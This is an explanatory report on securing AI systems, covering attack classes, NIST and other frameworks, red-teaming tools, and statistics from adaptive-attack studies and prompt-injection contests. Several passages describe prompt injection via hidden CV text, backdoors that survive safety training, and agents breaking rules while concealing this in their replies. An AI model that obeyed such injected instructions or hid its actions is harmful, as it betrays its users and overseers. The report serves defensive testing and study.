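# Security for AI systems across the defence lifecycle: testing, hardening, detection, response and recovery

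## What has to be defended, and what are the stages of defence?

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attempts to steal AI systems, mislead them, or turn them against their users. An AI system includes the model, which is the trained program that turns an input into a prediction or text. It also includes the prompts, data stores, tools and credentials around the model, and the software that runs it. The provider, which trains or serves the model, usually shares the work of defence with the deployer, which builds the model into a product or process.

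The field is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It counts more than 11,000 papers in the field on one preprint server from 2021 to July 2024. Much of the newer work concerns large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and agents, which use such models to take actions through tools, often over many steps.

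### The parts of an AI system

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiting tool in which a language model is instructed to score each CV against a firm's requirements. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes its staff's names in this form.) If the firm also lets the tool look up its hiring policies, keep notes on past candidates and email invitations, the tool has eight parts worth attacking.

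The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. An attacker with a copy can run the model without the provider's filters or account checks, retrain it to remove its refusals, and search it at leisure for weaknesses, some of which other models will share. Anyone who can write to the training data can change what the model learns, and anyone who can query the finished model may be able to extract some of that data, because models memorise parts of it. Researchers have recovered fragments of New York Times articles from language models by giving them a single sentence to continue.

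Three more parts hold text that the model reads while it runs. The system prompt is the deployer's standing instruction, here the one about scoring CVs. It can be a commercial secret, and it may show an attacker what the deployer has tried to forbid. It is also hard to keep hidden. Vassilev and colleagues cite tests in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. The retrieval store is the collection of documents that the system searches for text to add to the model's input. An attacker who can read it gets the firm's confidential files, and one who can write to it can steer the answers. In one demonstration, a single planted document served several different aims. Memory is the set of notes an agent keeps between sessions, so a note planted by an attacker remains after the conversation ends.

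The remaining parts let the system act. Tools are the functions it can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. Agent credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. A thief can use them to log in as the agent without going through the model, with every permission the deployer granted, until someone revokes them. The serving software loads the weights, assembles the prompt and passes on the output, so an attacker who controls it can gain control of most of the other parts. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on that platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That is sensible for a catalogue, but a defender has to cover the platform too, because an attacker will take whichever route is easiest.

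### The main classes of attack

For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: the training data, the model's parameters, the outside resources the model reads, or only the queries they send. A deployer can usually work out who has each kind of access, which narrows down which attacks to worry about.

- In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. A candidate who adds invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview has carried one out. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and use the bare term for a wider group that includes overriding instructions typed by the user.
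- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its provider has trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker here, whereas in a prompt injection the user is often the victim.
- Poisoning is tampering with training data, a retrieval store or an agent's memory to change later behaviour. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Some backdoors have survived both later fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and safety training.
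- Evasion alters an input so that the model misjudges it, often too slightly for a person to notice. The textbook case is a stop sign that an image classifier takes for a speed limit sign. Malware detectors have the same weakness, and so do the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, since those are usually classifiers too.
- Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. The copy is not exact, but it can perform about as well on the task. Vassilev and colleagues also count attacks that work out a model's internal structure from its answers, which researchers have partly managed against commercial language models.
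- Theft of weights is a break-in: the attacker copies the model file from wherever the provider or deployer stores or runs it. The result is the original model rather than an imitation, and no one can revoke it the way they would revoke a password.
- In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the builder takes from someone else, such as a dataset, a pre-trained model, a software library or a plugin. Checking the goods on arrival helps less than one might hope. Researchers have built models that look harmless at full precision and turn harmful once the deployer compresses them to run on cheaper hardware.

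These classes overlap. A backdoored model from a public repository involves both poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and an attacker may extract a model mainly to design better evasion attacks against the original.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

When someone reports a flaw in an ordinary program, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible, rewrite them and ship a patch. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit data, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit those numbers for flaws as they would audit open-source code. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, verify and diagnose, and some as inherent in the model or its training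 data.

Further training makes the bad behaviour rarer, but there is a theoretical reason not to expect much more than that. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not guarantee that an attacker will find that prompt with a feasible amount of effort, so making attacks harder is still worthwhile.

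The second difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. SQL injection exploits a similar flaw: an attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database executes them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately (a parameterised query), so the database cannot execute the data as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw in language models similar, while David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. They agree on the cause but disagree about the remedy. Inside the model, the instruction to score the CV and the text of the CV are one run of tokens, and nothing marks where the deployer's authority ends. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from trusted sources, or label the untrusted text, but these measures only lower the odds that the model will follow the wrong text.

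David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that anyone who cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. The argument is based on how present models work and does not prove that every possible model would have the same weakness. It still applies to every system built on present models, and it is a reason to limit what the system can do rather than try to make the model impossible to fool.

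Outputs also vary between runs. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software commonly draws one at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on Monday and compliance on Tuesday. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) relays advice to build layered defences "specifically designed for non-deterministic systems", and a little arithmetic shows why the point matters. Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

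$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass, and needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. This is why the field reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. A deployer can turn the randomness down, but that only makes the answer to one exact wording more stable, and an attacker can reword the attack. Variation also makes incidents harder to investigate, since replaying the attacker's input may not reproduce the same behaviour.

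### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

Writers on AI security use "lifecycle" in two senses. Most often they mean the stages of building a system: plan, develop, deploy and operate. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses these stages, with "design" in place of "plan", and lists the families of security controls that belong to each. This arrangement helps an engineering team see what to do now, but it is less useful for distinguishing kinds of defensive work. Eleven of RAND's fifteen families, including red teaming, logging and incident response, appear in all four stages, and recovery is not listed as a separate family.

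The other lifecycle, which this report uses, is that of defence. Its five stages differ in their inputs and outputs.

Testing means attacking one's own system to find flaws, and is usually called red teaming when people or tools play the attacker. Testers start with an inventory of the system's parts and a list of plausible attacks, and pass on a record of which attacks worked and how often. For the recruiting tool, a tester might hide instructions in a few hundred CVs and count how many are wrongly approved.

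Hardening uses that record to change the system before a real attack, so that an attack is less likely to succeed or would do less damage. The firm might require a person to confirm each invitation before the tool can send it. Hardening passes on the altered system, a list of the remaining risks, and working telemetry, meaning records of prompts, tool calls and the identities used.

Detection means examining the telemetry for signs of an attack or compromise, whether or not the system also blocks it. Its output is a declared incident, a judgement that events have met criteria the organisation set beforehand. Response starts from that declaration. Responders contain the incident, perhaps by suspending the tool and revoking its credentials, then investigate it and notify those affected. They pass on a root cause and an account of the damage, including which scores were false and which notes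 in memory came from the attacker.

During recovery, defenders use this account to repair the system, restore service and check that the repair holds. They then add the attack to the test cases for every later round of testing. Detection and response depend on telemetry set up during hardening. Without it, there is no data for detecting attacks, and responders cannot reconstruct what happened.

The five stages map fairly well onto the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024), which groups the outcomes of any security programme, AI or not, under six functions.

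| Function in the framework | Stage of defence | What the function covers |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | none; it directs all five | strategy, roles, policy, oversight, suppliers |
| Identify | testing | inventories of assets, known vulnerabilities, lessons from security tests |
| Protect | hardening | access control, data and platform security, generation of logs |
| Detect | detection | monitoring, analysis of events, declaration of incidents |
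| Respond | response | containment, eradication, root-cause analysis, notification |
| Recover | recovery | restoration of assets and operations, communication |

NIST (2024) described Govern as an addition to the other five functions when it announced the release. NIST draws the functions as a wheel and wants organisations to work on all of them at once, with response and recovery ready before any incident occurs, so the rows are not steps to complete in order.

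The five stages match NIST's functions least closely on repair. NIST puts eradication, the removal of whatever the attacker left behind, under Respond, and restoration under Recover. With ordinary malware these are separate steps, since an administrator deletes the malicious program and then restores the server from a backup. Removing a backdoor from a model may mean retraining the model, which does both at once, so the five-stage scheme counts all repair as recovery.

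## Which frameworks arrange AI security by stage?

Much of the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework stays the same when a system contains a language model. For example, a firm restores a crashed chatbot server much as it would a crashed payroll server. Two frameworks are meant to identify the work that changes. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile goes through the Cybersecurity Framework outcome by outcome, while *The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, goes through AI systems asset by asset.

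### The Cyber AI Profile

In NIST's terms, a "community profile" applies the framework to the shared concerns of one group of organisations, and NIST has published others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The framework divides its functions into 106 subcategories, each a short statement of something an organisation should achieve, such as "incidents are contained". Megas and colleagues kept all 106 and considered each under three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems themselves. Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own security work, for example to sort alerts. Thwart covers preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails, so it matters even to an organisation that runs no AI.

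Each subcategory has one row in a table. The row starts with general considerations, then gives, for each focus area, a proposed priority, considerations specific to AI, and references to other documents. Priority 1 is high, meaning that an organisation should typically address the subcategory first, and Priority 2 comes next. Priority 3 is "foundational", a label that Megas and colleagues use for important but less urgent outcomes and warn against reading as low. Where they found nothing specific to AI, the cell contains only "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

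For example, subcategory DE.CM-09 in the Detect table covers monitoring an organisation's hardware, software, running programs and their data for signs of trouble. Under Secure, its priority is 1. Megas and colleagues think organisations need new monitoring for AI systems because these can create and alter data, and can write and run their own code. They suggest watching the inputs for attacks and the system for odd behaviour. Under Defend, the priority is also 1, since AI tools may spot unusual patterns faster than people can. Under Thwart, it is 2, with a note that attackers' AI may use the victim's own computing resources.

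The firm with the recruiting tool compares the outcome with what it does now, and may find that it records logins to the server but not which emails the model sends or which files it looks up. The row's priority puts that gap near the top of the list. The row doesn't list the events to log or the thresholds for an alarm, so the firm has to follow the references. One is SI-04, the control on system monitoring in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Another is AML.M0024, the entry on logging AI telemetry in ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The firm also needs a second row of the Profile, PR.PS-04, because generating logs comes under Protect.

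The three columns overlap. The most concrete monitoring advice in DE.CM-09 is under Defend, where Megas and colleagues list unexpected file writes, calls to other software and newly generated programs as possible signs that someone has manipulated an AI system. This advice applies equally to the recruiting tool, since it and a security team's AI tools are both AI systems. Under Secure, they write that the methods of containing an incident remain the same, but under Defend they recommend AI-specific steps, such as rapidly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges. Those steps seem equally relevant to agents that don't do security work. Anyone protecting an AI system would therefore benefit from reading both columns.

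The priorities are best treated as defaults that an organisation can overrule for a stated reason. Megas and colleagues describe setting them as subjective, drawing on observation and expertise, and they expect organisations to raise or lower them. For example, incident response plans get a 3 under Secure, although the same cell lists procedures specific to AI. The numbers also do not indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve.

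The Profile is still an early draft. Megas and colleagues released it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed only the December draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent AI terms, more specific guidance based on risk, worked use cases, and a profile that stays stable over time. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May, the last of them on usability. An organisation that builds on the draft now should expect the considerations and priorities to change. The 106 outcomes are safer to build on because they belong to the finished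 framework.

The "SI" in the page's title stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the same technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. The text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change earlier documents, so the December draft keeps its old name. Anyone looking for NIST's work on AI security now has to search for both terms.

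A companion NIST project is meant to supply the detail that the Profile leaves out. It was known as COSAiS until 20 October 2026, and its page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adjusted to one kind of system. For example, the Profile includes the outcome that an agent should have only the permissions its role needs. An overlay would list the numbered controls the firm should apply to achieve that outcome, and explain how to apply them.

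NIST proposes five overlays, which cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST (2025) suggests that the developers' overlay could link the controls to two existing documents, one on secure development practices and the other on managing the risk that people misuse a model. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026. The outline covers only predictive models, and NIST (2026) plans to use its content in two later reports. The project page listed no draft for agents as of 20 October 2026, so a firm with an agent like the recruiting tool has to choose its own controls for now.

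### The AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser and Yu designed their grid as a companion to the Cyber Defense Matrix, an older grid for general security. They divide AI assets into eight classes, grouped under five themes (devices, applications, networks, data and users), and plot the classes against the six NIST functions. Each of the 48 cells contains a type of control, an objective or a kind of tool.

The main rule is that a class of assets gets a row only if defending it requires considerations, processes or tools specific to AI. Assets that ordinary security handles well belong in the older grid. Zeltser and Yu give the example of a server that runs a language model. Generic hardening of the underlying software platform would not cover the paths through which the server loads model files, where those files come from, or how memory is isolated on the graphics processors. Under a secondary rule for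 borderline cases, two assets share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools. A model that a firm runs itself therefore shares a row with a model that it uses as a paid service.

| Theme | Asset class | What ordinary security tools miss |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | AI-workload platforms | flaws in model-serving software, tampering with models before they load |
| Devices | AI orchestration tools | weaknesses in agent frameworks, plugins and system prompts |
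| Applications | AI-generated code | software dependencies that the model invented, insecure patterns from training data |
| Networks | AI gateways and routers | prompts and retrieved documents leaking in outbound traffic |
| Data | AI model | protection of weights, or evaluation of an outside provider |
| Data | Training data | poisoning and backdoors |
| Data | Runtime AI data | prompt injection, poisoned retrieval stores and agent memory |
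| Users | AI agent identities | large numbers of short-lived credentials, permissions that agents pass to one another |

The rule keeps the grid compact but leaves it incomplete. An earlier version had a row for graphics processors and containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run). Zeltser and Yu narrowed that row to its AI-specific part and left the rest to the older grid. They treat staff who use AI the same way, because such use extends ordinary patterns of work. These choices are a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but an organisation that used only the AI grid would overlook an employee's stolen password, which may be the easiest way into its AI systems.

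The matrix differs most clearly from NIST's draft in how it covers backups. The Profile has one row, PR.DS-11, for backups of everything an organisation owns. Under Secure, it lists model versions, training datasets and configuration files, but not an agent's memory or its retrieval store. A firm could back up its model, mark the row as complete and still have no clean copy of memory or retrieval data that an attacker had altered. The matrix makes this omission easier to notice because each asset class has its own Recover cell, and the one for runtime data includes restoring and re-indexing the database that holds such data. However, the matrix sets no priorities among its 48 cells, so it gives a small organisation little help in deciding where to start.

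Zeltser and Yu advise practitioners to read the grid's progression from left to right as a signal of maturity. This advice is doubtful because Recover is the last column, and an organisation could conclude that recovery can wait until everything else is in place, whereas NIST wants response and recovery ready before any incident. The placement of some entries is also debatable. For example, prompt-injection testing is under Detect, although a tester can do it long before there is an attack to detect. The rule about AI-specific defence applies to whole rows, not single cells, so some cells contain only generic measures.

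The grid is also meant for vendors. Zeltser and Yu encourage them to find the cells their products address and to treat thinly covered cells as opportunities. A kind of tool listed in a cell is therefore a sign of what a buyer might look for, not evidence that such tools work.

### Guides by building stage and catalogues of attacks

A team halfway through building a system will get more help from RAND's guide, which is divided into four building stages, than from either framework. RAND assigned weights to threats from lists by OWASP and BIML, then used the weighted sums to rank the controls within each stage by how much risk each could remove. This method is more explicit than the expert judgement behind NIST's priorities, but the ranking can be no better than the lists and weights it uses. RAND offers the ranking as a starting point.

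RAND deliberately repeats most control families across the stages, because a family may call for different choices at each one. Access control during training, for instance, mostly concerns the firm's own engineers, while in operation it must cover customers and strangers. Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection are exceptions, appearing only at deployment and operation, whereas logging appears from the design stage onwards. A team that follows the guide in order will therefore have logs in place before it needs them, but may start thinking rather late about what to look for in them.

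Catalogues of threats and mitigations are instead meant to ensure that defenders consider the right attacks. ATLAS numbers each technique (AML.T0020 is training data poisoning, AML.T0051 is prompt injection) so that testers, vendors and incident responders can be sure they mean the same thing. The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by how and when the attacker gets in: during development, through the input, or at runtime by some other route. It also includes controls, several of which Megas and colleagues cite, including limits on query rates and on a model's privileges.

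Such catalogues are strongest on work done before and during an attack. Zeltser and Yu place the ATLAS tactics in their Identify, Protect and Detect columns and put none under Respond or Recover. Megas and colleagues cite ATLAS in several response and recovery rows, but one of the entries they cite there is telemetry logging, which is a hardening task.

Zeltser and Yu also publish tables that link their rows to NIST's draft, ATLAS, the AI Exchange and several other frameworks. These could spare an organisation from repeating the same assessment for each customer or auditor, but they need checking before anyone relies on them. The table for OWASP's top ten risks of language-model applications lists the mishandling of a model's output under two numbers, LLM02 and LLM05, apparently because LLM02 comes from an older edition of the list.

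| Framework | Arranged by | What it helps to decide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | outcome, within the six functions | which gaps an organisation should close first | exact settings and tools |
| SP 800-53 overlays | type of AI system | which numbered controls to apply | drafts for most of the planned types |
| AI Defense Matrix | asset and function | which asset lacks a defence at which stage | priorities, ordinary hardware, staff |
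| RAND's guide | stage of building | what a project team should do now | recovery as a separate task |
| ATLAS, OWASP AI Exchange | type of attack | which attacks to test and watch for | which of an organisation's own assets lack a defence |

For most organisations, it probably makes sense to plan the programme with the Profile or the matrix and take the list of attacks from a catalogue. RAND's guide is the better choice for a single project with a launch date.

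### Which requirements are legally binding

None of these frameworks creates a legal duty by itself. Megas and colleagues describe the Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance, and their Profile is voluntary too. MITRE, OWASP, RAND, and Zeltser and Yu cannot require anyone to follow their documents, though a customer can write any of them into a contract. SP 800-53 is a partial exception because US federal agencies must already apply its controls to their information systems. The overlays may therefore matter in federal audits sooner than the Profile does.

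Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The attacks include poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The duty therefore extends well beyond hardening, and a provider that had trained its model to resist hostile input but had no way to notice or undo a poisoning would have difficulty showing that it complied.

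The recruiting tool would be a high-risk system, because the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act also gives "provider" a broader meaning than the one used so far. The term includes a firm that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if another company trained the underlying model. A firm that built the tool for its own recruiters could therefore have the provider's duties under Article 15.

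Those duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

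Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Article 55 is the part of the Act most directly relevant to the theft of model weights.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised European standards. If a provider of a high-risk system follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following NIST's draft, the AI Defense Matrix, RAND's guide or the threat catalogues does not create that presumption. A firm that has worked through the Secure column will have much of the evidence it needs, but must itself show how that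 evidence satisfies Article 15.

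## How are AI systems tested for security flaws?

Whichever framework a firm follows, much of its evidence will come from attacking its own system and counting how often the attack works. This success rate depends on who attacked, what counted as a success and which parts of the system were running, all of which differ between published tests.

### A test from start to finish

A tester begins by choosing an asset and stating the attacker's goal precisely enough for a program to check it. For the recruiting tool, the asset might be the email function, and the goal might be to make it send an invitation to a candidate who lacks a required qualification. The tester also decides what the attacker can control and see. A real candidate controls the text of one CV and sees only whether an invitation arrives.

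*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: full access, including the weights; access to the outputs and their probabilities; and access to the outputs alone. It is usually sensible to give testers more access than a real attacker would have, since a system that withstands their attacks should also withstand weaker ones.

The attacks can come from a published collection, from people, or from a program. Most programs that write attacks work in a loop. They generate candidate texts, score how close each came to the goal, and use the best ones to update how they generate the next batch. A person who rewords a failed attempt does much the same thing.

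The tester then runs the attacks against a copy of the system, with invented candidates and a mailbox that delivers nothing outside the test. Each run must start from the same state, because a note that one attack leaves in the agent's memory could make the next attack succeed. The copy must also be isolated from outside systems. After models under evaluation reached real organisations' systems in 2026, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) argued that the test environment is part of the security boundary. The paper recommends listing the tools, credentials and outbound network routes, and testing those routes, before a run.

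The testers then grade each run by deciding whether the attacker reached the goal. If the goal is an invitation, a short program can search the test mailbox for it. If the goal is to mislead the recruiter, a person or another model has to read the output and judge it.

Once the developers have made a fix, the tester reruns the attacks that worked and adds new ones, since the fix may stop only the wordings the developers had seen. The tester also runs ordinary CVs through the tool to check that it still does its job. The successful attacks are saved as a regression test, a set to rerun whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. Each attack needs several reruns, because one that works half the time will fail a single rerun half the time even if the fix did nothing, but will fail five in a row only about 3% of the time.

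### The main open tools

Five open-source tools help with different parts of this process.

| Tool | Owner | What it supplies | What the tester has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | ready-made probes for known weaknesses | attacks specific to the system |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | building blocks for automated attacks | a plan of attack and a definition of success |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | tests for applications built on language models | details of the application and its rules |
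| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | general machinery for running and grading evaluations | the security tests themselves |
| AgentDojo | academic benchmark | simulated workplaces with tasks for the agent and the attacker | stronger attacks |

NVIDIA's *garak* is the closest of the five to a conventional vulnerability scanner. The tester points it at a model, and it runs probes for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and other failures. According to Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025), it works with most systems that a program can reach over the web. It makes a good first check, but its stock probes aren't designed for this firm's CVs. NVIDIA and outside contributors still update it. AppSec Santa, a guide to security software, lists a release from February 2026, and a later version added confidence intervals for attack success rates.

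Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a framework for security professionals. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists its five components as targets, datasets, a scoring engine, attack strategies and memory. A tester combines these to pursue a chosen goal, over a long conversation if necessary, which takes more work than running garak. Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into the red-teaming agent in Foundry, its platform for AI developers, and AppSec Santa lists a PyRIT release from February 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is a hands-on analysis of PyRIT's gaps in testing agents, covering memory poisoning, tool misuse and attacks involving several agents.

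OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it planned to buy Promptfoo (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). Promptfoo now lists itself as part of OpenAI and keeps its code under the permissive MIT licence, and OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version. A firm comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's might still want to confirm Promptfoo's results with a second tool.

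The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for AI evaluations, including security tests. It handles prompts, tools, conversations and grading by a model. The institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September and still labels the software beta. The London non-profit Generality Labs maintains a companion collection of ready-made evaluations and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance.

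AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) places an agent in a simulated workplace, such as a Slack channel or a travel service. It pairs each user's task with an attacker's task, and a program checks the outcome of both, so the tester learns how useful the agent remains as well as how secure it is. Nasr and colleagues observe that new defences quickly beat AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The simulated workplaces are still worth using because testers can load their own attacks.

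Scanners that look for malicious code inside model files are a separate kind of tool.

### How much a success rate proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, the general form of the earlier calculation that gave 63%. Testers often have the reverse problem. Every attempt has failed, and they want to know how high $p$ could still be. The usual answer is a 95% upper bound, the value of $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

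$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is still about 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting in within 100 tries. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Small improvements are also hard to detect. Three successes in 300 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so a fix that cuts successes from six to three may have achieved nothing.

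Both formulas assume that $p$ is constant and that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker breaks these assumptions by learning from failures, so its fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than its first. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an automated attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel. The attacker's scores stayed low for a while, then rose sharply once it had found a few attempts that partly worked. A bound calculated from 300 attempts by an attacker that doesn't learn therefore does not apply to an adaptive attacker.

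Attempts can also be dependent in a way that helps the defender. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in one of them and never works in the other 99. An attacker who faces one of these scenarios at random has a 1% chance of success, however many attempts they make. Testers should therefore report the results and number of attempts for each scenario.

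### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Three of the defences relied on wording in the prompt, three on further training, four on filters, and two on a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know.

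For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. Others trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that come closer to the goal. A third kind used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also held a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

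They compared the search with one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Search | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| none | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |
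| Spotlighting (prompt wording) | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | a version of Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The second row, for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, is probably the most useful to a tester. The model would have passed the fixed test perfectly, but the search broke it in three-quarters of cases, with a median of 58 queries when it succeeded. Results were similar for jailbreaks, where reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against a defence based on prompt wording and every time against one based on training.

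This is strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks, but weaker evidence about how well each defence works. Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, and their search received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. Some of the defences also seem to have helped. Spotlighting cut the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome this model too. Nor do the results show that every kind of defence fails, because the tests left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues excluded these because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

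Human attackers did better than the automated search, but the comparison favoured them because it set a crowd, sometimes of hundreds, against a single run of the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A firm that can't recruit a crowd would therefore get a lot of value from an automated attacker. Newer work such as *GPT-Red* (2026) trains automated attackers by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

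### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a much larger contest, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. The 44 scenarios imitated real deployments, but the tools were simulated and the agents were not serving customers.

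More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every scenario. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside data, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Indirect attacks matter for the recruiting tool because a CV is outside data. Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single query made the model break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten queries were enough in nearly all scenarios. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

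*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the best successor, another Gray Swan contest. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. All the attacks were indirect, and in nearly every scenario an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and Gemini in all 37.

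The two contests do not show that prompt injection became several times harder within a year, because the later one required concealment and used different models and scenarios. Their success rates also have different denominators. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The 8,648 successes in the later contest amount to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

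For every model, successes in the later contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This doesn't establish that $p$ in the formula is constant, because the total combines people of very different skill working on different scenarios. Some of the curves steepened when participants found an attack that they could reuse widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The curves didn't flatten, so further effort kept producing successes.

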